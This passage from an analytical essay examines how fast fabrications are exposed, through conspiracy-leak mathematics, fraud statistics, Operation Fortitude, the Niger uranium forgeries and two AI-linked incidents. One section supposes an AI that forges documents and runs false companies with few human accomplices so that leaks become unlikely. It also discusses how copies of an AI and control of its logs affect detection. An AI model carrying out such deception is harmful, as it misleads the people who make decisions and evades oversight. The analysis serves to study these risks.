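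The headcounts are very rough. The figure of 30,000 is the entire staff of the National Security Agency, but *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* (Robbins, 2017) points out that perhaps only hundreds or even tens of people knew about the programme. With 300 people, the estimate of *p* would be a hundred times higher. All three secrets had also come out, so the sample includes none that stayed secret. Grimes acknowledges that this could make his estimate of *p* too high, but thinks his generous headcounts more than offset this.

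The original paper also contained a mathematical mistake. Its graphs showed the total chance of exposure falling as conspirators died, but a secret that has come out cannot become secret again. nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a comment on the journal's website, compared this to dead patients coming back to life. In the same discussion, the economist Richard Tol noted that statisticians had published suitable methods for risks that change over time decades earlier. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, fixed the equations for conspiracies that shrink. His main results assumed a constant number of conspirators, so the correction did not affect them.

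The formula also treats φ, the chance of at least one leak in a year, as the expected number of leaks. A chance can't exceed 1, so under the formula even a conspiracy of a billion people would average at most one leak a year and take at least three years to reach a 95 per cent chance of exposure. *Lek in samenzweringsuitlekformule* (2016), an article on the Dutch sceptics' site Kloptdatwel, notes that the rate should be *N* times *p*. That would cut the time for the Moon landings from 3.7 years to about 1.8. The mistake hardly matters for small conspiracies. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) still uses the capped rate.

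The ACFE's data also count against the idea that frauds with more conspirators are exposed faster. Frauds by one person, by two people and by three or more all had a median duration of 12 months. Larger groups may leak more but also find it easier to get round controls, since the person who approves a payment can be in on the fraud. However, these groups are far smaller than the ones Grimes considered.

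### What if the fabricator needs few accomplices?

In the exposure-rate model, leaks add *N* times *p* to the total. An AI that could forge the documents, answer the phone calls and run the false companies itself might need very few human accomplices, so leaks would add almost nothing. Even with the FBI case's high estimate of *p*, a conspiracy of five people would leak about once in 800 years. I wouldn't trust that number, since small conspiracies such as Watergate have come out quickly, but it shows that Grimes's argument gives little reason to expect a leak when a deception needs only a few people.

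Tips also come from people who aren't accomplices, such as colleagues who notice odd payments and customers who complain about missing goods. According to the ACFE, employees supplied 55 per cent of the tips, and so led to roughly a quarter of all detections. If AI replaced those employees and nothing replaced their tips, the exposure rate would fall by about a quarter and the typical fraud would last 16 months instead of 12. Customers and suppliers, who sent about a third of the tips, would still notice missing deliveries.

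Copies of an AI might not make up for the lack of human leakers. Grimes assumes that people leak independently, so a thousand conspirators have a thousand separate chances to feel guilty or make a mistake. A thousand copies of one AI may all make the same choice, and would then be little more likely to leak than one copy. But the people who run an AI can read its logs and ask it the same question thousands of times, which they can't do with a human suspect. Whether an AI has more or fewer secrets than a human conspirator depends a lot on who controls its logs.

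### Lies that only have to last until a decision

In the spring of 1944, the Allies needed Germany to keep troops away from Normandy for a few months. Their deception plan, Operation Fortitude, included an imaginary army group in south-east England under General George Patton, supposedly preparing to land near Calais. They supported it with false radio traffic, dummy landing craft and reports from British-controlled double agents. German aircraft could rarely fly over England to check.

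The landings on 6 June were certain to contradict any claim that the Allies would not attack Normandy, so Fortitude's planners presented Normandy as a diversion from a main attack at Calais, and the landings fitted that story. When Patton had to leave for France, they gave his imaginary army group a new commander. The story became less believable with each week that nobody landed at Calais, but by the end of July the Allies were breaking out of Normandy and no longer needed the deception much.

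A much cruder fabrication lasted about as long because hardly anyone examined it. In 2002, American intelligence agencies had reports from a foreign service that Niger had agreed to sell Iraq 500 tons of uranium. On 9 October, an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome documents that supposedly recorded the deal. The State Department's analysts doubted them almost at once, but the WMD Commission, an official American inquiry, found in 2005 that the CIA's main analysts did not request and obtain copies until several months later.

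Meanwhile, the claim reached President Bush's State of the Union address of 28 January 2003. The Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq Attempted to Obtain Uranium* reports that the IAEA, which was inspecting Iraq, had been asking for the evidence since at least December and received it on 4 February. In a transcript from PNNL, an American national laboratory, an inspector recalls that he was travelling constantly, and that when he finally had a couple of hours to sit down with the documents, they were obviously wrong. The agency told the United States on 3 March that they were forgeries and announced it on 7 March. American-led forces invaded on 19 March.

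The forger had made mistakes that were easy to find. One document mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. Another, dated October 2000, carried the name of Allele Habibou, who had left office as foreign minister more than a decade earlier (Prospect's *Niger, lies and uranium*). The documents also contained misspellings, forged signatures and a reference to an out-of-date law.

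The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Niger Conclusions* found that analysts at the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency did not read the forged documents carefully enough to see the obvious errors, even after they had obtained copies and heard about the problems. France had also told the United States that it had information about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium, and the Americans learned only on 4 March that this information came from the same forgeries.

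The false claim helped make the public case for war for months, and the CIA did not formally withdraw its reports until April, after the invasion. But the forgeries did not cause the war. The administration had other arguments, such as Iraq's purchases of aluminium tubes, and it invaded after inspectors had publicly exposed the documents.

Under the exposure-rate model, more frequent routine checks seem a poor defence against such lies. To have a 95 per cent chance of exposing the copper lie within two weeks, the bank would have to visit the warehouse almost six times a week. Three visits before approving the loan would be much cheaper. If the visits were independent and each had an 81 per cent chance of exposing the lie, it would have less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving all three. This only works if the bank can wait. A fabricator who invents an emergency can get a decision before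 anyone checks, as the *Sunday Times* reporter Phillip Knightley warned before the launch of the Hitler Diaries.

### Two AI fabrications that affected decisions

In December 2025, after a small earthquake in north-west England, a picture spread online that seemed to show serious damage to a railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail, which runs the tracks, stopped trains from crossing while staff inspected the bridge. They found no damage and reopened the line after about an hour and a half. The picture, probably made with AI, delayed 32 trains.

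Network Rail made a sensible decision, since a needless delay does far less harm than a train falling off a bridge. It could also easily reverse that decision. But a fabricator can exploit such caution repeatedly, and each false alarm may make people slower to respond to a real one.

A trial judge in Georgia signed an order in a divorce case that relied on two earlier court decisions that did not exist. The order stood until the state's Court of Appeals threw it out in June 2025. A lawyer for one side had apparently drafted it. The appeal judges suspected that an AI system had invented the decisions, and there may have been no intention to deceive. Anyone could have exposed the false citations by looking them up, but the trial judge signed the order before anyone did.

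### Which claims meet reality, and when?

The Lancaster picture failed quickly because people could go and look at what it described. People tend to test claims about physical things when they need to use those things. Customers order the copper, drivers try to cross the bridge that is supposedly open, and people try to eat the harvest that was reported. They do this for their own reasons, so false claims get checked even if nobody suspects a lie.

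Other physical claims can go untested for decades. Suppose an engineer falsely certifies that a bridge will withstand a flood that has a 1 per cent chance of happening in any year. Daily traffic doesn't test that claim, and the chance of such a flood within thirty years is only 26 per cent. A claim about an emergency stockpile can also go untested, since nobody may open the warehouse until the emergency.

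Even constant contact with reality does not expose a false picture if the people affected can't perceive the difference. Volkswagen's diesels emitted more nitrogen oxides on every journey than in the official tests, but the drivers could not see the gases. Likewise, Madoff's clients had no reason to discover that their money was gone as long as they left it in the fund.

Reality may never contradict a false claim about a private conversation or someone's intentions. The alleged uranium deal would have required moving 500 tons of material out of mines run by a consortium of foreign companies. But Niger's former prime minister also described a meeting in 1999. An intermediary had told him beforehand that an Iraqi delegation wanted to discuss "expanding commercial relations", which he took to mean uranium, and he said that he let the matter drop. Weighing a shipment or inspecting a mine could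 not show what the delegation had wanted. So although the IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003) concluded that the documents were forgeries, it warned that this did not prove Iraq had never sought to import uranium.
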